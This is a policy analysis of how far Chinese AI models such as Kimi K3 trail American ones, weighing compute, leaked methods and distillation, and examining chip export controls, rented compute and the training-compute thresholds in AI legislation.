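Kimi K3 looked much weaker in cyber tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. The American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did not do so in any.

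On UK AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary. They based their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 on ExploitBench alone, and they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full ability.

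Kimi K3 ranks third in the world on one index but scores less than half as much as the leaders on ExploitBench, a cyber test. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Timing could also explain the gap. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A model more than about three months behind the frontier would not yet have matched those gains in July, so the ExploitBench result is compatible with an ordinary lag of four or five months.

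Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents Kimi K3, released ten weeks later, as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Kimi K3's best results were in other areas, so they don't refute Amodei's estimate of the cyber gap.

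### Figures from late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index. It also reported that K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. The 93 days don't measure the gap to the frontier, because a model can quickly match one American rival while remaining well behind the best ones.

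If Kimi K3 were still the best Chinese model on the ECI, the backward-looking gap would have reached nine months by 5 December 2026, because OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March. K3.1 Pro has probably shortened the gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts that tighter limits on chips and distillation could lead to a gap of up to nine months.

### What the trend says about the cause

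The table calculates the gap for major Chinese releases in the same way, using Epoch AI's scores from September 2026. Each model was the best Chinese model on the ECI when it came out. In the last column, the lower figure measures the gap from the first American model to score higher, and the upper figure measures it from the last record-setting American model that the Chinese model beat.

| Chinese model | Release | ECI points behind the best US model | Months behind |
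|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.0 | 1.1–4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 5.1 | 5.3–8.5 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 2.7 | 3.3–3.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 6.7–7.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 6.9 | 5.7–7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 7.6 | 5.0–6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 8.2 | 5.2–6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 5.2 | 4.4–5.3 |

From November 2025 to July 2026, Chinese models' lag at release fell from about seven months to about five. Given the uncertainty in the scores, this may not be a real trend. Between November and May, the gap in points nearly doubled even though the lag in months shrank. The gap in points then dropped after May.

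Suppose first that Chinese and American labs know the same methods and differ only in compute. Under the earlier conversion from ratios to months, a constant compute ratio gives a constant gap if effective compute grows at a steady rate. At 15x a year, a five-month gap corresponds to a compute ratio of about 3, and a seven-month gap to about 5. If the ratio doubled every year, the gap would widen by about three months a year.

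If the lead rests on private methods, the gap is the time until a method leaks or a follower rediscovers it, plus the time needed to build a model with it. For example, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and scored higher on the ECI.

With distillation, the delay starts when the follower gains access to the stronger model's outputs, usually when that model is publicly released. It ends when the follower has collected the outputs, trained on them and released its own model.

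| Source of the gap | Expected gap in months | Effect of faster progress at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Constant compute ratio, shared methods | Steady if growth is steady | Fewer months, same difference in points |
| Growing compute ratio, shared methods | Widens | Depends on how fast the ratio grows |
| Methods that leak | Leak time plus rebuilding time | Same months, larger difference in points |
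| Distillation | Time from the teacher's release to the student's | Same months, larger difference in points |

A steady gap of five to seven months is therefore equally consistent with a constant compute ratio, leaking methods or distillation. It fits a rapidly growing compute ratio less well. If the American compute advantage had doubled every year since 2023, the gap should have widened by more than half a year, but it did not. Either the advantage grew more slowly, or Chinese labs offset it with efficiency gains, copied methods or distillation.

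The gap between American and Chinese models looks more like a fixed delay of five or six months than the result of a constant compute ratio, because its size in points changed with the frontier's speed. The best American ECI score rose at about 7 points a year between April and October 2025, then at about 21 points a year until late April 2026. If a constant compute ratio caused the gap, and both sides sped up together, the gap in points should have stayed about the same. Instead, it nearly doubled between November and May. The frontier then rose by only 0.8 points before Kimi K3 came out, and the gap shrank.

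Part of China's apparent catch-up in July came from a pause in American progress, at least among released models. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty about releasing them.

This is weak evidence for copying. It rests on a handful of releases, whose scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, and it assumes that ECI points rise in line with the logarithm of effective compute. A lab could also produce the same fixed delay without anybody's secrets if it could afford each new size of cluster six months after OpenAI.

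The American companies Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, also trail the frontier, even though export controls do not limit the chips they can buy in the US. On Epoch AI's scores, their August 2026 models, Muse Spark 1.2 and Grok 4.6, were about six months behind the frontier and scored below Kimi K3. A gap of that size therefore doesn't show that a lab is short of chips. Something other than access to hardware, such as methods, data or staff, must explain much of their lag, and it could explain part of China's too.

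Epoch AI estimates that training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek V4 Pro and about 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Eight and a half months after GPT-5, DeepSeek came close to its level with about a seventh of the training compute. If the gain came only from progress shared across the field, training efficiency would have to improve about 15x a year. That rate is well within Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, so shared progress could account for the whole difference. Distillation could also account for some of it, and the estimates are too imprecise to separate the two.

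Better evidence would come from events that change one possible cause of the gap but not the others. If compute is the cause, a sudden change in Chinese labs' access to chips should change the gap after roughly the time it takes to train a new model. The effect should be smaller if leaks or distillation matter more. Researchers would need to compare labs that lost access with labs that did not, because the gap also depends on how fast the frontier advances.

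American labs sometimes withhold finished models, which offers another way to test how Chinese labs catch up. Rivals can't distil a model before its release, but they may still learn its methods from departing staff or stolen documents. If Chinese models reach the same level at a regular interval after each public release, however long the lab waited, distillation becomes the more likely explanation. If the interval is regular only when counted from the date the lab finished the model, compute or leaked methods fit better. Outsiders rarely know when a lab finished a model, though the February date for Mythos Preview is one of the few exceptions.

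Differences between domains could also help test whether distillation explains Chinese progress. Distillation should work best where American models answer freely and worst where they refuse, as they often do with requests to write cyberattacks. A persistent Chinese lag in cyber, after allowing for the jump in April 2026, would therefore support the distillation explanation. A Chinese lead in an area would count against distillation as the full explanation there, because Chinese developers could not have distilled that level of skill from any American model. Kimi K3's first place in front-end coding is a small example, but the ranking is based on votes on web pages and is weak evidence of how Moonshot would do at a harder task with no American model to follow.

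## What can chip export controls do if the lead rests on compute?

If American labs lead because they have more computing power, the US government can try to preserve the lead by keeping advanced chips from Chinese labs. It has done this since October 2022, with rules that it has tightened, partly relaxed and tightened again.

### Why governments can control chips

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three other firms supply nearly all of the high-speed memory. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods that foreign factories make with American technology. Every leading chip factory uses American technology, so Washington can restrict the sale of chips that never enter the US.

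Chips are also easy to count and compare. US rules score each one by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800. A regulator can add up the scores of the chips in a building and cap the total.

Finding chips after they leave the factory is harder. Large clusters use a lot of electricity, but *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that China could hide one at an aluminium smelter or near the Three Gorges Dam, where heavy power use is normal. A Chinese lab can also use chips in another country over the internet, so no chips cross China's border for customs officers to inspect.

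### What a lab loses with each chip

A lab needs chips for experiments, training and serving users, and when it runs short it can choose which of these to cut. The final training run is the easiest to protect because it takes only a small share of research compute. If the lab protects it, experiments get less compute, so researchers test fewer ideas, and at smaller scales. The lab's next model may still arrive on time, and the shortage may weaken the one after it.

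A lab that cuts back on serving users loses revenue it could have spent on more chips. Cutting back also limits how long its models can reason before they answer. A chip shortage hampers reinforcement learning too, because a model has to generate many attempts at each problem while it trains.

A lab that can't buy the best chips can often buy weaker ones, but it then needs more of them, and more electricity and networking to run them together. Export controls therefore raise the cost of compute, somewhat like a tax. Aschenbrenner guesses that they tripled Chinese labs' costs.

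### Why the effect takes time

Export controls stop new deliveries, but labs keep the chips they already have. CSIS counted 790,000 A800s and H800s in China. These are versions of Nvidia's A100 and H100 made for the Chinese market, and the US banned their export to China in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s and released it 14 months after the ban. V3 is therefore weak evidence about whether the ban worked.

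The earlier conversion from ratios to months gives a sense of how slowly a shortage builds up. Suppose a follower receives no new chips at all but learns every method the leader uses. Its compute stays constant while the leader's grows, and the gap widens each year by:

months added per year = 12 × log(yearly growth in compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the freeze adds about 7.1 months to the gap each year. If efficiency grows tenfold, it adds only 4.9 months, because more of the leader's progress comes from methods that the follower also gets. In either case, the gap would grow by less than two months in the first three months after a complete cut-off. Benchmarks can't reliably detect a change that small, because Kimi K3's score alone was compatible with a gap of anywhere from three to seven months.

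In practice, chip export controls probably take time to have an effect. A lab can move chips from other work to its final training run, which hides the shortage for a model or two. Companies also stockpile chips when they expect a ban. Relaxing controls has a delayed effect too, because a lab that receives better chips still needs months to install them, run experiments and train a model.

### The controls since 2022

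On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own. The rules on purchases covered chips that exceeded limits on both their own speed and the speed of their connections to other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections. New rules on 17 October 2023 restricted those chips too. Since 2023, sales to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China have also needed licences.

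The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. It extended licensing requirements to advanced chips worldwide and, for the first time, to the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

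This created confusion about what was still illegal. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, without the required licences. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies predated the Diffusion Rule and still applied.

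Washington also reopened some direct sales. In April 2025 it had required licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the 2023 limits, but that summer it agreed to grant them. From 15 January 2026, it reviewed licence applications for the much stronger H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. The conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the US, independent testing there, and safeguards on who can use the chips remotely, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The administration also put a 25% tariff on these chips, according to *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a commentary from the British think tank Chatham House.

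None of these rules dealt properly with rented computing. Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, noted in early November that US law did not restrict cloud companies from selling compute to Chinese customers. But on 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for supplying advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world. It applies if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials review applications case by case, and the requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

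"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, at one data centre or across several that work as a unified whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to the rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) equates this with about 750 H100s or 330 Blackwell B200s. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek V4 Pro. Training GPT-5 would take the same chips about seven years, based on Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute.

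The limit therefore leaves enough computing power for experiments and for serving a moderate number of users, but very little for training a frontier model. A Chinese company could also try to rent just under the limit at several unconnected sites. This would work better for serving users than for training, because training needs chips that communicate constantly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese labs to train models in China and serve users from abroad.

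An operator that starts supplying Chinese customers after it receives its chips also needs a licence if it exceeds the limit. Operators that did so before the rule have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but much less so to one that has all the chips it needs.

The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The same document formally cancels the Diffusion Rule, which removes the export classification for model weights. The US therefore tightened its controls on compute while dropping a control on model weights, which are a product of both compute and secrets.

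### The defence bill

Congress may soon reverse part of the relaxation. Its leaders plan to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico report that he supported them.

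The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The H200, one generation older, is already available case by case. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. The third bill in the package, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the package's final text.

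The Chip Security Act is meant to help locate chips after they are sold, but its details could make it weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. According to Rehman, who has no legal training, the bill gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism, which could be electronic location checks or just periodic inspections. An operator could move chips before an inspection it expects, so Rehman argues for random or very short-notice visits.

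### Smuggling, renting and domestic chips

Chinese labs can get around the controls by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or buying Chinese ones. According to SemiAnalysis data reported by AIAIAI.FYI, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If an H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, that is enough power for roughly a million H100s. The same power would run fewer Blackwell chips, since each draws more, but they would have more computing power in total.

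A million H100s would be a large addition to China's supply. CSIS, using older SemiAnalysis data, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled ones. About 1.9 million of these were H20s and similar chips, and an H20 has less than a sixth of an H100's TPP. The 1.5-gigawatt figure is one firm's estimate of an illegal trade, so it could be far off. But if it is roughly right, the controls have made chips more expensive and less convenient for China but have not come close to an embargo.

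Renting is better documented, because data centre operators sign contracts. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Since the November rule, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators delayed or cancelled. This is the best available indication of how much business the rule affects, though delayed deals may still go ahead under licence.

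Washington has less control over Chinese-made chips than over China's other sources of compute. CSIS projected that Huawei would supply 1.9 million Ascend chips over 2024 and 2025. In 2022, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without ASML's most advanced machines, by using several exposures to produce patterns too fine for a single exposure. How quickly this supply can grow matters much more for the future of the lead than for the models labs are training now.

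### Moonshot's rented chips

Moonshot, which developed Kimi K3, is the best-documented case of a leading Chinese lab relying on computing abroad. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing K3. In July, two weeks after Moonshot announced K3, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for a significantly larger successor.

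By November Moonshot was looking for computing capacity in Europe. *Moonshot AI sucht laut CNBC Blackwell-Rechenleistung in Europa* (Dobler, 2026), citing CNBC, put the company's request at 8,000 Blackwell chips or more, about 24 times the new rule's limit. At 40% of peak speed, 8,000 B200s could perform nearly 6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, not far below Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-5. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says Moonshot mainly wanted the capacity to serve users, though it also asked about training clusters.

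Moonshot may also have had access to banned chips inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the company signed a deal to rent 32 servers containing the B300, another Blackwell model. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, far too few for a model like Kimi K4. If the documents are genuine, they mainly show that a well-known Chinese lab could rent smuggled hardware at home.

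The November rule changed Moonshot's plans within days. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that the company had dropped a $150 million agreement to use Blackwell chips at a data centre in Indonesia. At the late-October rental price of $7.72 an hour for a B300, that sum would pay for about 2,200 chips for a year, and a long contract would probably buy more. This is strong evidence that the rule reduced Moonshot's access to compute, at least for now.

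Any delay to Moonshot's models is still only a forecast. The company usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses overseas computing entirely, The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter. In that case, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027.

The effect of this on the gap depends on how good each release is. Suppose Moonshot's models are always five months behind the frontier at release. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, the gap grows from five to 11 months before each new model and averages eight. If it releases one every 12 months, the gap grows from five to 17 months and averages 11. But if each release brings only the improvement that Moonshot used to make in six months, the company falls another six months behind every year. That is within the five to seven months that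 the simple calculation gave for a complete freeze on chips.

Slowing Moonshot would not necessarily slow China's AI progress, since Alibaba, DeepSeek or another lab could replace it as the country's leading lab. The estimate also comes from anonymous sources and assumes a total loss of access, whereas the rule leaves room for licences and smaller clusters.

Even so, the rule is close to the sudden change in chip access that could help separate the possible causes of the gap. But American labs strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time, and one of the anonymous sources partly blames those defences for a delay at Z.ai. If Moonshot's next model is late, the delay alone won't show which measure caused it. Comparing Moonshot with labs that trained mostly on chips in China would help, since all of them face the same obstacles to distillation.

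### Could China put enough chips in one lab?

CSIS projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025, about three times China's 4.6 million, and that the American chips would be better on average. But Barath Harithas, who wrote the analysis, argues that China needs only one lab with enough chips to match the leading American labs, so national totals are the wrong measure. The largest American training cluster at the time had about 100,000 chips, or 2% of China's projected total. Harithas thought China could probably keep up as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and a million chips.

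This is a good reason not to treat a threefold national advantage as a threefold advantage for OpenAI or Anthropic. It is less convincing as evidence that China could match them, because a lab needs compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. If the final run takes about a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, a lab that wants to match a 100,000-chip run and the research behind it needs about a million chips of similar quality. That would be over a fifth of China's projected stock, and many of the chips in that stock are weaker and run incompatible software, or already serve customers of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

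In 2022, Beijing launched the National Unified Computing Power Network, a programme for pooling compute that aimed for more than 300 exaflops (300 billion billion operations per second) by 2025. Harithas projected about 30 times as much for five leading American labs at the end of 2024, although that figure is based on the H100's highest advertised speed and may exaggerate the difference.

Moonshot's search for chips abroad is evidence that China has not concentrated its chips so far. Moonshot had China's best model in July, yet it was trying to rent a few thousand chips in Indonesia and Europe. It would have had little need to do so if it had access to a large national cluster. Beijing could be favouring another lab, perhaps in secret, but there is little sign of one in the available results.

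Harithas also expects that China will eventually be unable to keep up by concentrating its chips. If a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030, China will not be able to assemble enough from smuggled, downgraded and domestic hardware. On this view, the controls can succeed even if China matches the largest American training runs for several years. The argument assumes that training runs will keep growing, which the smaller run behind GPT-5 gives some reason to doubt.

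### Do controls make Chinese labs stronger?

Another objection is that a shortage of chips forces Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's success to better memory management and synthetic data rather than access to the most advanced chips. Harithas expects China to look for algorithms that need much less compute, which would make the controls less relevant.

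Some of this has surely happened. But DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and a richer lab can apply the same techniques to a larger cluster. Efficient methods would help Chinese labs catch up only if the methods stayed private or helped small clusters more than large ones, and most of the evidence on how methods scale suggests they help large clusters more.

The argument about self-reliance is stronger. An export ban guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers they might otherwise lose to Nvidia. After the US restricted Huawei's use of Android in 2019, the company built its own operating system, HarmonyOS. In 2023 it surprised US officials with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with 5G capability that export controls were meant to prevent. Huawei is also trying to remove American components from its chip supply chain. Harithas considers this much harder than replacing Android, because HarmonyOS could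 draw on open-source software, while chip design tools require decades of specialised knowledge.

China's government has organised itself for a long contest. In 2023 it created a Central Science and Technology Commission, led by Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who also directs money to "bottleneck" technologies through a separate semiconductor group. In July, Chow reported that Beijing had publicly objected to the plan to put chip controls in the US defence bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the US acted alone on remote computing (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

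The main disagreement is about what China would have done without controls. If Beijing would have pursued its own chips just as hard, selling it H200s gives Chinese labs more compute now and gains the US little later. If the controls caused most of that effort, they may lengthen the US lead over the next few years but shorten it in the 2030s. US measures against Huawei gave China strong reasons to seek independence three years before the first AI chip controls, so the effort would probably have continued without the controls. They may still have sped it up by giving Chinese chipmakers a protected market.

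### Are chips still the choke point?

Chatham House goes further and argues that chips no longer determine who can develop advanced AI. It gives three reasons: smuggling makes controls hard to enforce, better algorithms can substitute for computing power, and countries increasingly benefit from spreading AI through their economies rather than from having the best model.

The enforcement problem is real, but chips can be very important even though controls leak. Smugglers would have little business if Chinese labs didn't need the chips. The second reason relies on DeepSeek, which trained V3 with chips it could buy legally before the 2023 ban, and Chatham House itself accepts that controls have limited Chinese companies' computing resources. The third may strengthen the case for controls, because serving millions of users takes chips. Small models are the exception, since companies can run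 them on cheaper hardware that US rules don't cover.

Chatham House has a stronger argument when it says that chip controls shouldn't be the only policy. It proposes adding compute thresholds, limits on who can send queries to advanced models, and checks on access through the cloud. If compute mattered much less than it does now, the limits on queries could still work, but the thresholds could not, because they assume that the models with the most training compute are also the most capable.

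## Do compute thresholds still catch the most capable models?

A compute threshold works only if training compute predicts capability well enough to show which models need oversight. The prediction doesn't have to be exact, since covering a harmless model just creates some unnecessary paperwork, but the threshold fails if it misses a dangerous one.

Compute is a rough predictor of capability. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, it explained only about 45% of the variation in scores, even among models from major developers. But before they start training, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, so a law based on compute, unlike one based on tests of finished models, can apply before a dangerous model exists.

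### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has additional obligations, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of whether governments could also regulate how developers run their models.

American laws and bills generally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, according to the text on the legal database Counsel Stack. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model.

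President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same figure. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that the order was justified by concerns about AI's effects, such as making biological weapons easier to build, but its threshold measured an input, compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The main proposal in Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that also sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts reinforcement learning toward it. It adds two higher tiers based on a company's finances over the previous three years.

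| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new frontier model, and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Pay a licensed outside body to assess safety continuously |

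The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties of this kind on developers. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws this clause targets.

The last action listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session on it in September and wanted to add rules on containing models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

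### Capable models below the line

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that some very capable models fall below these thresholds. It estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro's training compute was about a tenth of the American threshold and 3% below the EU's. The estimate's margin of error is surely larger than 3%, so nobody outside DeepSeek can say whether the model crosses the EU threshold.

GPT-5 was OpenAI's best model when it came out in August 2025, but Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute, 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would put it below the 10²⁶ threshold. The older and weaker GPT-4.5 would probably be above the threshold, even if it took only a tenth of the compute that Mertens and colleagues assumed. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act because of GPT-4.5, but it would not have to publish the report on GPT-5 that the bill requires for each new frontier model.

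The failure of compute thresholds to catch the most capable models may be temporary. If training compute grows fivefold a year from GPT-5's level, flagship models will pass 10²⁶ FLOP within about three months. The problem below the frontier, however, gets worse with time.

### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

The earlier conversion from ratios to months also shows how quickly better methods erode a compute threshold if the growth rate is set to the yearly gain in efficiency.

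For a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today, the table shows how long it takes until 10²⁵ is enough.

| Yearly gain | Where the figure comes from | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, first broad training only, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training | 1 year |
| 16x | MIRI, median across capability levels, 2023–2025 | 10 months |
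| 60x | MIRI, weighted average across the same levels | 7 months |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports that published estimates range from 3x to 60x. The upper end comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index, the analysis finds the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, then fits a line through them over time. The average of these lines depends on weights the author chose subjectively. The author's forecast for the following year was 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

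Lines like these rest on only a handful of models each, and Epoch AI notes that the method has occasionally produced rates as absurd as 30,000x a year. Nor is 60x a year credible as a long-run rate. At that rate, a capability that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, would now need about 3 × 10²⁰, which eight H100s could perform in a little over a day at 40% of their peak speed. At 3x a year, it would need about 3 × 10²⁴, already well below the EU's threshold.

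Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest amount of compute that reached a modest score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing. Among major developers, it fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. When they included small developers, it fell close to 8,000-fold. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the sample, these drops come to about 6x and 60x a year. Small developers often build on other companies' models, which may explain part of the difference. A 15% score is far from any dangerous capability, and the compute needed for harder skills may not fall as quickly.

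### Wider access and a moving frontier

Better efficiency lets more developers afford to reach a given capability, and lets each developer reach a higher capability with the same budget. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls these the access effect and the performance effect.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train this year, so regulators set a threshold there. A leader trains with 10²⁷ FLOP and a smaller developer with 10²⁵. Over the next year, efficiency improves tenfold for both. The leader's 10²⁷ FLOP now achieves what 10²⁸ would have a year earlier, so it is still 100 times ahead in effective compute, and the threshold still covers it. But the smaller developer can now build a model with the dangerous capability using only 10²⁵ FLOP, which the threshold misses.

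Thresholds can therefore keep identifying the most capable models while missing dangerous capabilities in less capable ones. How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest developers' models, so overseeing those companies gives governments early warning and some time to prepare. The leading developers could use that time to build defences with their better models, for example by finding and fixing software flaws. In biology, attackers may have too great an advantage for this to work, in which case a threshold that only provides warning offers little protection.

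Private methods slow the access effect. If only the leader knows how to get a tenfold gain, the smaller developer in the example still needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the dangerous capability, so the threshold still covers its model. But the leader could reach that capability with 10²⁵ FLOP, and the regulator couldn't tell this from the compute figure. A threshold works best when all developers are equally efficient, and private methods make some more efficient than others.

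Compute thresholds may also erode more slowly for small developers than the field's average suggests, because the largest gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* depend on scale. But that study leaves out better data and post-training. The 50-fold and 8,000-fold drops include both, so they are the better guide to what a small developer can do.

Some dangerous systems need so little compute that no general threshold would cover them. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, according to Pilz and colleagues, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Gupta and Reddie describe models with only millions of parameters that the Ukrainian military runs on small, cheap processors. These specialised systems need their own rules, and missing them doesn't mean that thresholds fail to catch frontier models.

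### Distillation, reinforcement learning and long reasoning

A developer that distils a stronger model can stay below a threshold because it needs much less compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. BERT was tiny by today's standards, so the ratio may not hold for current models. If it did, a model nearly as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 3 × 10²⁴. The American definitions count compute from the original training run and from later modifications to the same model. Under that wording, the teacher's compute doesn't appear to count towards a new model trained on its outputs.

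Thresholds can also miss models improved by reinforcement learning. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many thresholds designed before reasoning models would have missed them. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but this changes little if the amount is small. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adds a fifth as much for reinforcement learning. The total is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is under the American threshold. If the gain on graduate-level science questions were as large as o1's, the model would do as well on them as one trained with 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

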